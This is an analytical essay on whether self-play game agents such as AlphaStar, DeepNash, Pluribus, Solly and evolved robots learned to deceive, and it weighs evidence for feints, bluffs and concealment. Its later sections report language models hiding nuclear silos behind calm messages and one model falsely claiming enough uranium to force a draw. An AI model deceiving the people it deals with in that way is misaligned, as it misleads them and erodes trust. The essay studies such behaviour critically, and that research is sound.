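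So the agents could retain some information about objects that had gone out of sight and find their way back to a place, which is enough to make a mistaken belief possible. This isn't evidence that the seekers ever had one about a hider, because no test measured where an agent believed another player was. The counting test also couldn't have detected a false belief that somebody had induced. Nobody moved a box back after it had disappeared, so the answer supported by the evidence was always correct.

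### What a decoy would look like

Active deception in this world could take several forms. A hider could run east in plain view and then double back behind a wall. The hiders could build and lock an empty fort, then hide behind something unremarkable on the other side of the field, so that the seekers waste time fetching a ramp and climbing in. Or one hider could show itself to draw the seekers away from its teammates.

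Using one hider as bait doesn't help the team while the bait is in view. The hiders get −1 whenever a seeker sees *any* of them, so one visible hider brings the same penalty as three. Scoring each hider separately would have made this kind of sacrifice worthwhile.

The feigned run also loses points if it happens after preparation. Each step in view turns a +1 into a −1, so a run that exposes the hider for ten steps has to save the team more than ten other steps in view. A team with a sound fort can't gain from this, because hiders whom no seeker ever sees already score 144, the maximum. During preparation, a hider loses no points by showing itself, and if the seekers can watch, a false trail would only take time. But hiders have little time to spare, and Baker and colleagues note that teams of one or two often couldn't lock all the boxes in play.

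Building an empty fort as a decoy would use up boxes as well as time. The forts in the published examples take two boxes and a wall, or three boxes, and some games have only three boxes. But other games have nine, and by about 100 million games the seekers had learned to climb into forts, a habit that a decoy would exploit. So the game seems to have left some room for decoys. The hiders also had points to win back after the seekers learned to jump into forts, and again after they learned to surf.

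The hiders won games back by means other than deception, most likely because locking a ramp is a better tactic than building an empty fort as a decoy. A locked ramp stops every seeker, including those that a decoy wouldn't fool. Locking is also easier to discover by chance, because dragging even one ramp away makes the game a little harder for the seekers, while an empty fort wastes boxes unless the hiders also have somewhere else to hide.

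The agents could have used decoys without the researchers noticing. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, but an empty fort built as a decoy would produce the same numbers as an occupied one. They also examined individual games, so they would probably have spotted a common, successful decoy, but they could easily have missed a rare one.

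### Hide-and-seek since 2019

Newer versions of the game give the agents a better chance of inventing a decoy. In *AgentGarten* (2026), the players start from a pretrained model with general knowledge of objects and tools, which presumably includes the idea of a lure. One hider prepares the scene, then one seeker takes its turn. Both see the world through generated first-person images and act by writing short programs. After each round of five games, each side reviews what happened and adds lessons to a written playbook. The hiders were building shelters out of panels by round 4, and the seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by round 10. That is at most 50 games, compared with 100 million for the 2019 agents, although they had to learn everything from scratch.

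The report on *AgentGarten* highlights three behaviors: a hider blocking an entrance with a panel, a seeker carrying a ramp to a wall and climbing over, and a seeker moving the ramp closer after its first jump fell short. None is a decoy. Feigning a run would have been pointless, since the seeker takes over only after the hider has finished and doesn't receive the hider's observations. But a hider could have built an empty shelter as a decoy. The absence of one in only ten rounds is weak evidence, but it suggests that an agent that knows about decoys won't necessarily build them when a plain barrier will do.

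Other recent work changes what the two sides know about each other. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) put the game on small wheeled robots. The hider privately follows one of several possible routes, and the seeker knows the options but must infer the choice from partial observations. A hider could exploit the seeker's belief with a feint, such as setting off along one route and then switching to another, but the research instead aims to get the other player to reveal its goal. In the mathematical model in *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route* (2026), the hider sees part of the seeker's route and may move to a new spot, which incurs a penalty. The hider benefits from what it learns about the seeker but doesn't plant false evidence.

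Decoys do appear in systems designed to deceive. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) places real agents among decoy agents, while an observer watches their behavior and tries to infer which ones matter. The researchers compute policies specifically to distort that inference, and under some settings the agent that the observer judges most important is, on average, a decoy. By contrast, OpenAI's hide-and-seek reward had no term for what the seekers inferred.

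The rules of a game can also make false evidence worthwhile without directly rewarding deception. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the party game Among Us inside Minecraft. Two secret imposters try to kill six crewmates, who can vote to eject anyone they suspect. The players are vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, and they did not learn the game through self-play. Some of the imposters also had prompts that described deceptive tactics. The imposters created false evidence by pretending to carry out the crew's tasks, and imitating ordinary crewmates was the kind of deception that most clearly separated winning models from losing ones. An imposter has to stay in view of players who would vote it out if they knew its role. OpenAI's hiders did not have this problem, because the seekers already knew who they were and only had to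 see them.

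## Did AlphaStar learn to feint in StarCraft II?

AlphaStar probably made moves that worked as feints now and then, but there is very little evidence that it learned to feint. StarCraft II suits feints better than OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena does, because a player can show an opponent a few soldiers while giving up almost nothing.

### Scouting in the fog

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army, and tries to destroy all of the other player's buildings. Vice's *DeepMind's StarCraft Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* explains that the fog of war forces players to scout constantly. They send a worker across the map early, fly cheap units over the enemy base later, and leave single soldiers along the roads as lookouts.

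Scouting gives a player patchy information that soon goes out of date. After a scout leaves, the player's map still shows buildings as the scout last saw them, but troops disappear once they are out of sight. AlphaStar played under similar limits. According to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, its input included enemy units only while its own units could see them. A player who sees eight soldiers walking toward the north base therefore has to guess where the rest of the army is, and a feint exploits that guess.

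### Human games first, then a league

DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings and then 16,000 games won by much stronger players. Vinyals and colleagues tested a version trained only by imitation, and it ranked above 84% of human players.

The network also received a summary of a strategy taken from a human game, which the researchers call z. It contains the first 20 buildings and units the human made, plus a record of which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. The policy is written

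π(aₜ | sₜ, z),

the probability of taking action a at time t, given everything the agent has observed and done so far (s) and the strategy summary z. During later training, the main agents sometimes got extra reward for following z. But z doesn't record where the troops went, so it can't have told AlphaStar to feint. AlphaStar could only have picked up a feint from the human moves it imitated or from its own later games.

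In those later games, the agent got +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It also received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. This penalty matters for the feint claim because it could preserve a human habit even if that habit didn't help the agent win.

These games took place in DeepMind's league. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three "races", played against themselves and earlier players. Three "main exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. About half of a main agent's games used a rule that favored difficult opponents, choosing opponent B for agent A with a probability proportional to

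(1 − P[A beats B])ᵖ,

where p controls how strongly the rule favors the hardest ones. Take p = 2 and two possible opponents, one that A beats half the time and one that A beats 90% of the time. The weights are 0.25 and 0.01, so A faces the harder opponent in 96% of these games. If an exploiter had discovered a diversion that reliably beat the main agents, they would have faced it again and again until they learned to resist it.

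Vinyals and colleagues trained a version of AlphaStar with no human data, in a simplified setup with one map and one race. It reached a rating of 149, compared with 418 for the game's built-in "very easy" opponent and 1,540 for the version with all the human data. An agent this weak is unlikely to have mastered coordinated attacks on two bases, so the experiment gives no evidence that the league could have invented feints without human help. A much longer run might have gone differently, but the AlphaStar that people played against had learned a great deal from human examples.

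*Take That, Humans*, a 2019 summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that AlphaStar adopts and improves human strategies rather than inventing its own. If so, any feint it made probably began with a human player, even though the engineers didn't design it.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known claim that AlphaStar learned to feint comes from *AI Deception*, the 2023 survey by Park and his co-authors, which gives two versions of it. In the summary, AlphaStar pretends to move its troops one way while secretly planning an attack elsewhere. The main text says that it sends forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there, and that AlphaStar's "game data demonstrate" this.

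Both versions cite one source for the feint, Kelsey Piper's Vox article *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, published on January 24, 2019, the day DeepMind broadcast its demonstration. It is a news story for general readers and opens with the result, that AlphaStar won all but one of its games. Even the clearest description of a feint in a story like this would be one writer's interpretation of what happened on the screen, not an analysis of game data.

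Park and his co-authors also write that these deceptive capabilities helped AlphaStar "defeat 99.8% of active human players", a figure from the Nature paper that Vinyals and colleagues published nine months after the January matches. But those matches used what the Nature paper calls "a different, preliminary version" of AlphaStar, which played only one race on one map, had no camera limit and could act more often. Even if the January agent feinted, that would not show that the later one did, let alone that feinting explained its rank.

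The Nature paper on the later agent reports no feints. Vinyals and colleagues measured win rates, ratings, action speeds and the mix of units each agent built. None of these measures would reveal a diversion, so the lack of a reported feint isn't evidence that the agent didn't use one.

By 2025 the claim had become stronger. The survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues refers to false troop positions, which go well beyond a distraction. A feint misleads an opponent about the plan behind troop movements, but the troops an opponent sees in StarCraft are normally where they appear to be. The survey doesn't mention the exception, a Protoss ability called hallucination, which creates harmless copies of real units.

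### What else could the troops be doing?

Suppose a replay shows AlphaStar making what looks like a classic feint. Eight of its soldiers walk up to the opponent's north base, and the opponent's army rushes north. The eight soldiers then retreat, and AlphaStar's main force destroys the south base.

Sending the eight soldiers north was a feint only if the opponent saw them and moved defenders in response, expecting a larger attack there than the one that was coming. The southern attack must have benefited from this. AlphaStar must also have sent the soldiers north because such moves draw defenders away, not for another reason that happened to have the same effect.

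The same eight soldiers could have gone north for several other reasons. They may have gone there to kill workers, which players call harassment. DeepMind described agents in its league that sacrificed two Oracles, a type of flying unit, to disrupt the opponent's workers and economy. A raid like that can be worthwhile even if the opponent's army never moves. The soldiers may also have meant to attack but turned back when they met more defenders than expected. They may have been scouting, or they may have become separated from the main army through poor coordination, which is quite possible for an agent that can fully see only one part of the map at a time.

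StarCraft replays record what both players did and can be watched from either player's point of view, so they can help distinguish between these explanations.

| Explanation | What many replays should show |
|---|---|
| Feint | The force stays where the opponent can see it, avoids costly fights, and leaves once the defenders have come; the main attack is already on its way |
| Harassment | The force goes for workers and often does enough damage to repay its losses, whether or not there is a second attack |
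| Attack called off | The force is large enough to beat the defenders AlphaStar knew about, and turns back on meeting more |
| Scouting | The force is small and cheap, goes where AlphaStar's information is old, and leaves after a look |
| Poor coordination | Groups get separated at all sorts of times, usually with no benefit |

Replays in which the opponent ignores the soldiers would best distinguish a feint from harassment or scouting. Harassers would start killing workers, and scouts would look around and leave. Soldiers sent only as a feint would have little left to do, although a good player would probably turn an ignored feint into a real attack. Timing also helps, because if the main army sets off for the south only after the defenders have gone north, AlphaStar may just have reacted to an undefended base.

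One striking replay can't settle the matter, because coincidences like this should be common. Say AlphaStar makes ten short forays per game, and each has a 10% chance of coming just before an unrelated attack somewhere else. The probability that a game contains at least one apparent feint is then

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

These numbers are invented, but with similar ones, a viewer of ten matches would see several apparent feints even if the agent never feinted. Commentators are also used to explaining moves by human players. A reader commenting on Shamus's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* (2019) argued that the commentators were reading human intentions into AlphaStar's odd moves. This is only a blog comment, but the worry is reasonable.

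A better check would be to compare the forays that the opponent saw with those it didn't. For each one, an analyst could record how far the defenders moved and whether an attack followed elsewhere. If AlphaStar had learned to feint, its main attacks should follow the visible forays much more often, particularly when the defenders had moved. Hallucinated units would be especially informative because they do no damage, which rules out harassment. A group of them left in plain view of the enemy would also be hard to explain as scouting.

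DeepMind released all the games AlphaStar played on Battle.net, StarCraft II's online matchmaking service. They come from three stages of training: after imitation only, after 27 days in the league, and after 44 days. Comparing these stages could show whether AlphaStar copied feints from people or learned them in the league. If the imitation-only version made apparent feints as often as the final one, AlphaStar probably copied them and the league added little. If feints became more frequent and better timed with training, the league was rewarding them. The three versions faced opponents of different strength, which would complicate the comparison but not invalidate it.

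### MaNa turns the army around

In the clearest case of one player manipulating the other's army movements in these matches, AlphaStar was the one manipulated. In December 2018 it had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind broadcast recordings of these games in January, then had MaNa play a live game against a new prototype that had to use a camera view as people do. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, credits MaNa's win in that game to careful scouting and an army built around Immortals, a heavily armored Protoss unit.

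MaNa also found a way to keep AlphaStar's army near its base. He used a flying transport to drop Immortals at the edge of AlphaStar's main base. AlphaStar's army, which was on its way across the map, turned around to deal with them. MaNa picked the Immortals up before the army arrived, and when it set off again, he brought them back. He did this several times while building the force that won the game. *Wired* described the tactic as a feint.

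MaNa's raid on AlphaStar's base is a doubtful case of deception by the definition used here. AlphaStar's army went home because Immortals were attacking its base, and they would have kept attacking if the army had stayed away. If AlphaStar's network held anything like a belief that the base was under attack, that belief was true. AlphaStar's mistake was sending the whole army when a few units would have been enough. The raid was harassment that also pinned down an army, and it would have worked just as well if AlphaStar had known MaNa's entire plan but still reacted in the same way.

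If other agents in the league had often used small raids to pull an army out of position, the prototype should have learned not to send its whole army home. Its failure in this game suggests that such raids were rare in its training games, or at least not very successful. This is some evidence against the idea that the January agents were skilled at feinting, but it isn't strong, because the prototype had trained for only seven days and drops from a transport are just one kind of diversion.

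Players who studied AlphaStar's games also complained that it reacted too little to what it scouted. On Battle.net, they found weaknesses in how it blocked the entrances to its bases and dealt with armies of aircraft. TLO, who worked with DeepMind on the project, noticed that the later version didn't always catch everything when he attacked in several places at once. A well-timed feint depends on noticing whether the defenders have fallen for it, and these complaints don't suggest that AlphaStar was especially good at that. An agent that reads its opponent badly can still have a habit that fools people, though.

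### Did feints help it outrank 99.8% of players?

AlphaStar's final version was rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, though it did not play most of them. It played 90 games there and won 61, as Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reported. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, thought 50 to 100 players could probably still beat it, according to Kahn's *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2* (2019).

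AlphaStar's wins in the January matches have a much simpler explanation than deception. Many observers thought it won because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than any human could. Korzekwa (2019) examined this complaint in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* and found it "mostly correct". Slashdot's *Can DeepMind's AI Really Beat Human Starcraft II Champions?* quotes one critic, Aleksi Pietikäinen, who wrote that AlphaStar was winning "specifically because it is demonstrating superhuman execution". It also cites a calculation by Ars Technica that DeepMind's limits seemed to allow 50 actions in a single second. AlphaStar's average speed was lower than either professional's, but it could still have been faster in short bursts during a battle.

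Speed doesn't explain the later version's rank as easily. DeepMind had tightened the limits on AlphaStar's actions by then, and TLO wrote that its control was excellent and precise but no longer felt superhuman. In the simplified test setup, Vinyals and colleagues found that halving the number of actions allowed hardly changed AlphaStar's rating (1,536 instead of 1,540), while removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. They suggest that without a limit the agent may refine its unit control during training instead of learning varied strategies. The final AlphaStar therefore needed more than speed, and much of its strength probably came from precise control and an efficient economy.

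Unfamiliar strategies may also have helped. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quotes the AI researcher Vanessa Volz, who thought that AlphaStar's unusual play in the January matches had surprised the professionals. For instance, AlphaStar built far more workers than people consider sensible. A player who has never seen a strategy before will misjudge it even if nobody plants false evidence, so this kind of surprise differs from deception, although in both cases the opponent expects the wrong thing.

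Feints may still have helped AlphaStar reach its rank. Nobody trained a version that couldn't feint and compared the two. The 90 games were also against people who mostly hadn't faced AlphaStar before and didn't know who they were playing, which favors tricks that work only once. But Park and his co-authors are guessing when they write that deception helped, and other explanations have better support.

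### The best case for the claim

Besides the one news article, AlphaStar's training gives some reason to believe that it learned to feint. It imitated nearly a million human games and probably picked up some of the diversions in them. It then trained in a league to beat a changing set of opponents under fog of war, where drawing defenders away is useful.

AlphaStar's training makes this more plausible. A second network estimated AlphaStar's chance of winning at each moment, and moves that led to a better position than expected became more likely. This network received the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own. When a small force drew the enemy army north, the estimate could therefore rise at once, even if AlphaStar itself couldn't see where the enemy had gone. Training could then reinforce the move for its effect on the opponent, minutes before the game was won. The extra information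 also helped learning in general. Agents trained with it won 82% of their games against a fixed set of opponents, compared with 22% for agents trained without it. AlphaStar didn't have the second network in matches, but the habits it had reinforced would have remained.

The defender can also point out that the definition in *AI Deception*, the systematic inducement of false beliefs, doesn't require AlphaStar to have intentions. A feint would count if it fooled opponents and helped to win games, even if the agent had copied it from a human player or had no concept of a belief.

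This is a good argument that AlphaStar probably feinted sometimes, but calling the behavior "systematic" requires direct evidence. Park and his co-authors had such evidence for another of their examples, a text-based murder game called *Hoodwinked*. Language models playing the killer made sympathetic remarks about the victims, which measurably reduced the chance that other players would identify the killer. For AlphaStar, they cite no count of feints, no measure of how opponents responded, and no specific game.

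## Which other self-taught agents hide the truth, and which show something false?

The evidence of concealment or deception is better for several other agents than for AlphaStar. Evolved robots learned to hide a source of food from one another, and agents for Stratego and poker-like games learned to bluff. The clearest example of a false statement comes from a language model that did not learn its game through self-play.

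### Robots that stopped lighting up

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, put ten simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for every time step near the food and lost one for every time step near the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others might get pushed away. Each robot could also emit a blue light that the others could see.

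The researchers evolved these robots instead of training them by reinforcement learning. Each robot had a small network with 33 connection strengths, which started at random values. In every generation, the best 200 of 1,000 robots became the parents of the next 1,000, with some mixing and random mutation. The researchers ran this for 500 generations and repeated the whole process 20 times. The robots always competed against others from the same evolving population, so the setup closely resembles self-play.

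At first the robots flashed at random, about half of the time. Even random flashing gave the food away, because robots that found the food stayed there, and a crowd of flashing robots is bright. To measure this, Mitri and her co-authors divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them from brightest to dimmest, and recorded how often the food lay in each. The information in the light is then

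I = (Hₘₐₓ − H) / Hₘₐₓ,

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of those four proportions and Hₘₐₓ is the entropy when all four are equal. I is 0 when the light gives no hint about the food and 1 when it gives the direction perfectly. It peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. For a sense of scale, I would be 0.12 if the food were in the brightest quarter 50% of the time, in the next two 20% each, and in the dimmest 10%.

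Then the robots began to turn off their lights. The information fell steeply between generations 16 and 46, and after generation 52 the robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food.

The others never completely stopped shining their lights near the food, and 11.2% of all the robots still had their light on for more than half of their time there. Mitri and colleagues explain this by the coevolution of shining the light and following it. As the light became a less reliable sign of food, other robots followed it less, so shining it there put a robot at less of a disadvantage. The evolutionary pressure to keep the light off near food therefore weakened before the light stopped giving any information about where the food was.

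The robots' behavior is a nearly pure case of concealment. Even in the final generations, they were slightly attracted to blue light on average, which suggests that the light still weakly indicated where the food was. If they had learned to lure each other toward the poison, following the light should have become a bad strategy. The robots also had no memory, since their networks connected the sensors directly to the wheels and the light, so the closest thing they had to a belief was a tendency to turn one way or the other.

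The phrase "information suppression" in the paper's title is accurate. National Geographic's headline, *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, uses the stronger word "deceive", which is defensible only if deceiving includes keeping someone from learning a truth, as in Chisholm and Feehan's negative deception. The article also mentions "flat-out lies", but as something natural selection may favor in animals.

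### Stratego, where every piece starts out hidden

In Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces with their ranks hidden from the opponent. When two pieces fight, both players see what they are, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. The strongest piece is the 10. The Scout, a 2, is among the weakest, and the Spy is weaker still but can capture the 10 if it attacks first. A player conceals a piece by keeping it out of fights, although moving it reveals that it isn't a bomb or the flag, which can't move.

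Google DeepMind (2022) announced DeepNash, an agent that learned Stratego from scratch by self-play and reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, a large online site for the game. In one game, DeepNash gave up a 7 and an 8 while locating many of its opponent's best pieces, and kept its own key pieces hidden. It won despite being behind in material. This was concealment, because the opponent lacked information about DeepNash's best pieces but had no evidence for anything false.

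DeepNash also bluffed. In DeepMind's best example, it used a Scout to chase a piece it knew was an 8, as though the Scout were something much stronger. The human opponent thought the Scout was probably the 10 and tried to ambush it with the Spy, but the Scout captured the Spy. DeepMind's researchers call making a piece seem stronger than it is "positive bluffing" (a different use of "positive" from Chisholm and Feehan's).

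The opponent's conclusion was reasonable. Only a 9 or a 10 beats an 8, and each player starts with one of each and eight Scouts. Suppose that a 9 or 10 in the right place would chase an 8 90% of the time, and a Scout would do so 5% of the time. If the unknown piece is equally likely to be any of these ten, the probability that it is a 9 or a 10 is

(2 × 0.9) / (2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.82.

These rates are invented, but they show how a player can reason well and still form a false belief about the piece in front of them. The example is far better than anything available for AlphaStar because the opponent's response shows what they believed. They would not have brought out a Spy to ambush a piece they thought was a Scout. This counts as active deception, at least if deception doesn't require intent.

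Negative bluffing is the reverse, in which an opponent mistakes a strong piece for a weak one. DeepMind's researchers give an example with DeepNash's 10, but it is less convincing. Once players know that weak pieces sometimes act strong, they may mistake an advancing strong piece for a weak one that is bluffing. The opponent then has a false belief, but DeepNash may only have moved its 10 the way a 10 normally moves. The case for calling this a bluff would be stronger with evidence that DeepNash was moving the 10 in a way more typical of its weak pieces.

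DeepMind illustrated both kinds of bluff with positions from individual games, but it didn't report how often DeepNash bluffed or how often people fell for it. The examples show that DeepNash's play sometimes misled people, but not how regularly, because an agent that plays many games will produce some positions that look brilliant in hindsight.

According to Sokota and colleagues, the best humans were still better than machines at Stratego after DeepMind's announcement called the game "mastered". Their own program, Ataraxos, then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It had played 163 million games against itself, a figure that Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026) takes from Ars Technica. It later won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship.

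Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. If the program had depended on a few tricks that work only on people who haven't seen them, he should have recognized them and started winning. Whatever bluffing it does must therefore work fairly well against someone who expects it.

Sokota's team also built a version for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. They write that good play there takes more bluffing and "sandbagging", passing off a strong piece as a weak one. Their program beat three of the four top-ranked humans. It very likely misled opponents to do this, but that is an inference from what the game demands, and the main paper on Ataraxos gives no bluffing rate either.

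### Poker and Liar's Poker

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm presented in 2019, was the first program to beat top humans at no-limit Texas hold'em with more than two players. It learned a basic strategy by self-play and refined it by searching ahead during each hand. Park and his co-authors include it in their survey of AI deception because it bluffed human players into folding.

A large bet normally suggests strong cards, so a bluff gives the other players evidence of strong cards that the bluffer doesn't have. But a fold is weaker evidence of a false belief than the Spy's ambush was, because a player who thinks there is a fair chance of a bluff may still fold if calling costs too much. And if opponents expect bluffs as often as they happen, as they would at equilibrium, a bluff may not mislead them on average.

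Bluffing also helps to conceal a player's good hands. Before acting, Pluribus works out how it would play every hand it could be holding, and balances its bets across them so that its play doesn't reveal which one it has. If it bet big only with strong cards, opponents would soon learn to fold whenever it did. A big bet on a weak hand can therefore misrepresent that hand and also help to hide the strength of the others.

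More numbers are available for Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained it by self-play with the same basic algorithm as DeepNash. In Solly's three-player version, each player holds three random digits from 1 to 3 that the others can't see. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears among all nine. A bid of "four 2s", for instance, is correct if there are at least four 2s. The next player either challenges or makes a higher bid. If everyone else challenges, the bidder can let the bid stand or make one higher bid, called a rebid. At the end, the last bidder wins a unit from each of the others if the bid was correct, or pays each of them a unit if it wasn't.

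A bid is evidence about the bidder's hand. If a player bids "four 2s" while holding two, at least two of the six digits they can't see must also be 2s, which happens about 65% of the time. If the bidder has no 2s, the bid is correct only 10% of the time. So a player who hears that bid should suspect that the bidder has some 2s, and a bidder without any has given the other players misleading evidence. A player who trusts the bid and raises it may end up with a losing bid. Dewey and colleagues mention that in self-play, unreasonably high bids often earn a reward because an opponent bids even higher and loses. Bluffing could plausibly develop this way, although the same reward would also encourage recklessness.

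Solly rebid in about 33% of hands against pairs of veteran players, compared with about 8% for each human. Dewey's team interprets this as Solly bluffing more than people do and notes that it departs from what human players have long considered good strategy.

A rebid isn't necessarily a bluff. A player with a lot of 3s might open with a misleading bid on 2s, wait for the challenge, and then rebid honestly on 3s. A player with a poor hand might rebid on whatever digit the others seem least likely to challenge. Dewey and colleagues report only the rebids, but they recorded the games, so someone could count the bids that Solly made without the digits to back them up.

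It's also unclear whether the extra rebids helped. Solly won 0.17 units per hand over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.15, so the lead could be luck.

Two language models, GPT-4.1 and o3, were probably the easiest opponents to deceive. They generally assumed that nobody bluffs, so a false bid should have changed their estimates a lot. In the two-player game, Solly won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3. But 83% of its wins against GPT-4.1 came from its own bids turning out to be correct, so it seems to have beaten that model mostly by bidding well, with little need for bluffs.

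### Feints with a body

A physical feint doesn't require hidden information, because it only has to mislead the opponent about the next move. OpenAI reported something like this in 2017, two years before its hide-and-seek study. It trained simulated humanoids by self-play in simple contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks, and listed "faking" among the skills they discovered, along with tackling and ducking. In the penalty game, the kicker moved quickly from side to side once it was close to the ball, which the researchers took as an attempt to fool the defender.

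The kicker's footwork may well have been a feint. The defender could see the kicker's body but not where the ball would go, and a step to the left is some evidence of a kick to the left. The footwork may also have been a clumsy humanoid shuffling to line up a shot without falling over. OpenAI published videos and win rates, which don't show whether the defender tended to move the wrong way before the kick.

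Liu and Peng (2024), in *Feint Behaviors and Strategies*, instead built feints in by hand and tested them mainly in a simulated boxing game. They divided a punch into three parts: the arm goes out, the glove makes contact, and the arm comes back. Because the way back looks roughly like the way out in reverse, they could cut the contact and join pieces of the other two parts. The resulting movement starts like a real punch and ends in a natural position without hitting anything.

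A fake punch earns no reward by itself, so the system pairs it with a real attack. It chooses the real attack first, then searches for a feint that leaves the boxer in the right posture to deliver it. For example, a feint that ends with the left foot forward can't lead into an attack that starts with the right foot forward. The agents earn their reward by landing punches, whereas some other researchers reward agents for deception itself.

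Liu and Peng argue that existing learning methods can't model feints effectively on their own, because feints take intricate planning. One of their reasons is the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a punch that lands ten steps after the feint is worth only about 35% of its value. This is a real difficulty, but it can't be a general barrier to learning deceptive moves, because DeepNash learned to bluff with the Scout without being given a template, and that bluff also paid off only later.

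Agents with the built-in feints earned more reward under all four learning algorithms that Liu and Peng tried. The designers created these movements as fake punches, but it is less certain that they fooled opponents. An opponent with more kinds of movement to guard against might do worse even if it never mistook a feint for a punch. Researchers often don't specify what counts as fooling someone. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, describe a review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games, 39% of which gave no formal definition of deception.

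### Language models with a secret weapon

False evidence is much easier to identify when agents can talk, because an observer can compare what they write with what they do. *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) makes this comparison for 15 language models in 54 matches of a two-player war game with fog of war. A player can win by launching a nuclear bomb, which requires a missile silo, 25 units of uranium, and the location of the enemy base. The opponent never sees the player's uranium stockpile and sees the silo only by scouting it. On each turn, a player takes up to three actions and may send the opponent a message.

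These models received the rules in a prompt instead of learning the game by self-play, and nothing carried over from one match to the next. Nobody told them to bluff, but they had already learned from human writing, which includes plenty of bluffing. They are useful as a comparison, but not as evidence of what self-play produces.

Ricci sorted the messages by keyword. When a player built a silo, the message mentioned anything nuclear only 14% of the time. In 36% of cases it was calm talk about the economy or similar topics, such as "peaceful development continues". Players announced building tanks 41% of the time and attacking 22% of the time, so they mentioned silos less often than other routine actions.

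Leaving the silo out of a message is concealment at most. The peaceful-sounding messages are harder to classify. A player that builds a mine and a silo on the same turn but writes only about securing resources has said something true and left out the important part. "Peaceful development" comes closer to implying something false, which would be enough to meet Cohen's definition of deception.

Ricci does not claim that the pattern proves deliberate secrecy. The message was optional, and a model handling three actions may have left out the silo unintentionally. In his figures, placid messages also accompanied 33% of attacks, almost the same rate as for silos, even though the victim of an attack finds out about it anyway. These models may simply write calm messages about the economy by default.

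In the last four turns of a match, 28% of the eventual loser's messages contained a threat or a boast, compared with 27% of the winner's. Ricci calls the losers' boasts "genuine emergent deception", which seems too strong. In most matches the winner's bomb was secret until it went off, so the loser often didn't know it was losing. Ricci himself gives this as the reason losers so rarely conceded. A loser that boasted because it expected to win wasn't bluffing. The keyword search also can't distinguish empty threats from real ones.

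Language models may deceive more often by being vague than by lying outright. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* found that agents' deceptive messages in games of Among Us were mostly hedged or evasive, and rarely plain falsehoods. The agents became more deceptive under social pressure, but more deception was not reliably linked to winning.

One exchange in Ricci's matches contains a specific false claim. DeepSeek V4 Pro told its opponent, GLM 5.2, "I have 25 uranium now and my silo is operational", and offered peace as the alternative to defeat. The silo was real, but DeepSeek had 24 units of uranium, one too few to launch. GLM, which couldn't check the stockpile, accepted a draw and replied that DeepSeek's uranium position "was credible".

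Unlike the AlphaStar case, this one includes a false statement, a target that appears to have believed it, and a decision based on it. But DeepSeek may have miscounted, or already been counting the next turn's uranium. If the statement was a lie, it may not have helped. GLM had only 11 units and could not reach the silo in time, so DeepSeek could probably have won outright by waiting one more turn.

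## Can an opponent trained by self-play be made to believe something false?

GLM left a written record of its conclusion when it replied that DeepSeek's uranium position was credible. A seeker in OpenAI's game or a defender in StarCraft leaves no such record, so an observer has to look for the belief inside the network or infer it from play. If these agents have beliefs, a feint can badly mislead one of them on a particular occasion. But self-play tends to teach an opponent how often to expect feints, and once it has learned this, feints can't leave it worse informed on average.

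### Where a belief could be

One way to define an agent's belief is as a probability that a researcher can read from its network's memory. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small component trained to read a hidden fact from the memory, as in the object-counting test. A probe can succeed even on an untrained network, because a network with random connections still carries traces of what it has observed. Baker and colleagues therefore trained a comparison probe on a network with random, frozen parameters. Only what a probe can read beyond that baseline is evidence of what the agent learned.

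The networks trained by Lambrechts and his co-authors and the attention head in the Generals.io agent suggest that agents can hold such estimates. When the Generals.io head pointed well away from the enemy general, the agent may have lacked information, misjudged the information it had, or been misled. Straka's figures don't show which. None of these researchers deliberately gave an agent false evidence to see whether its estimate changed.

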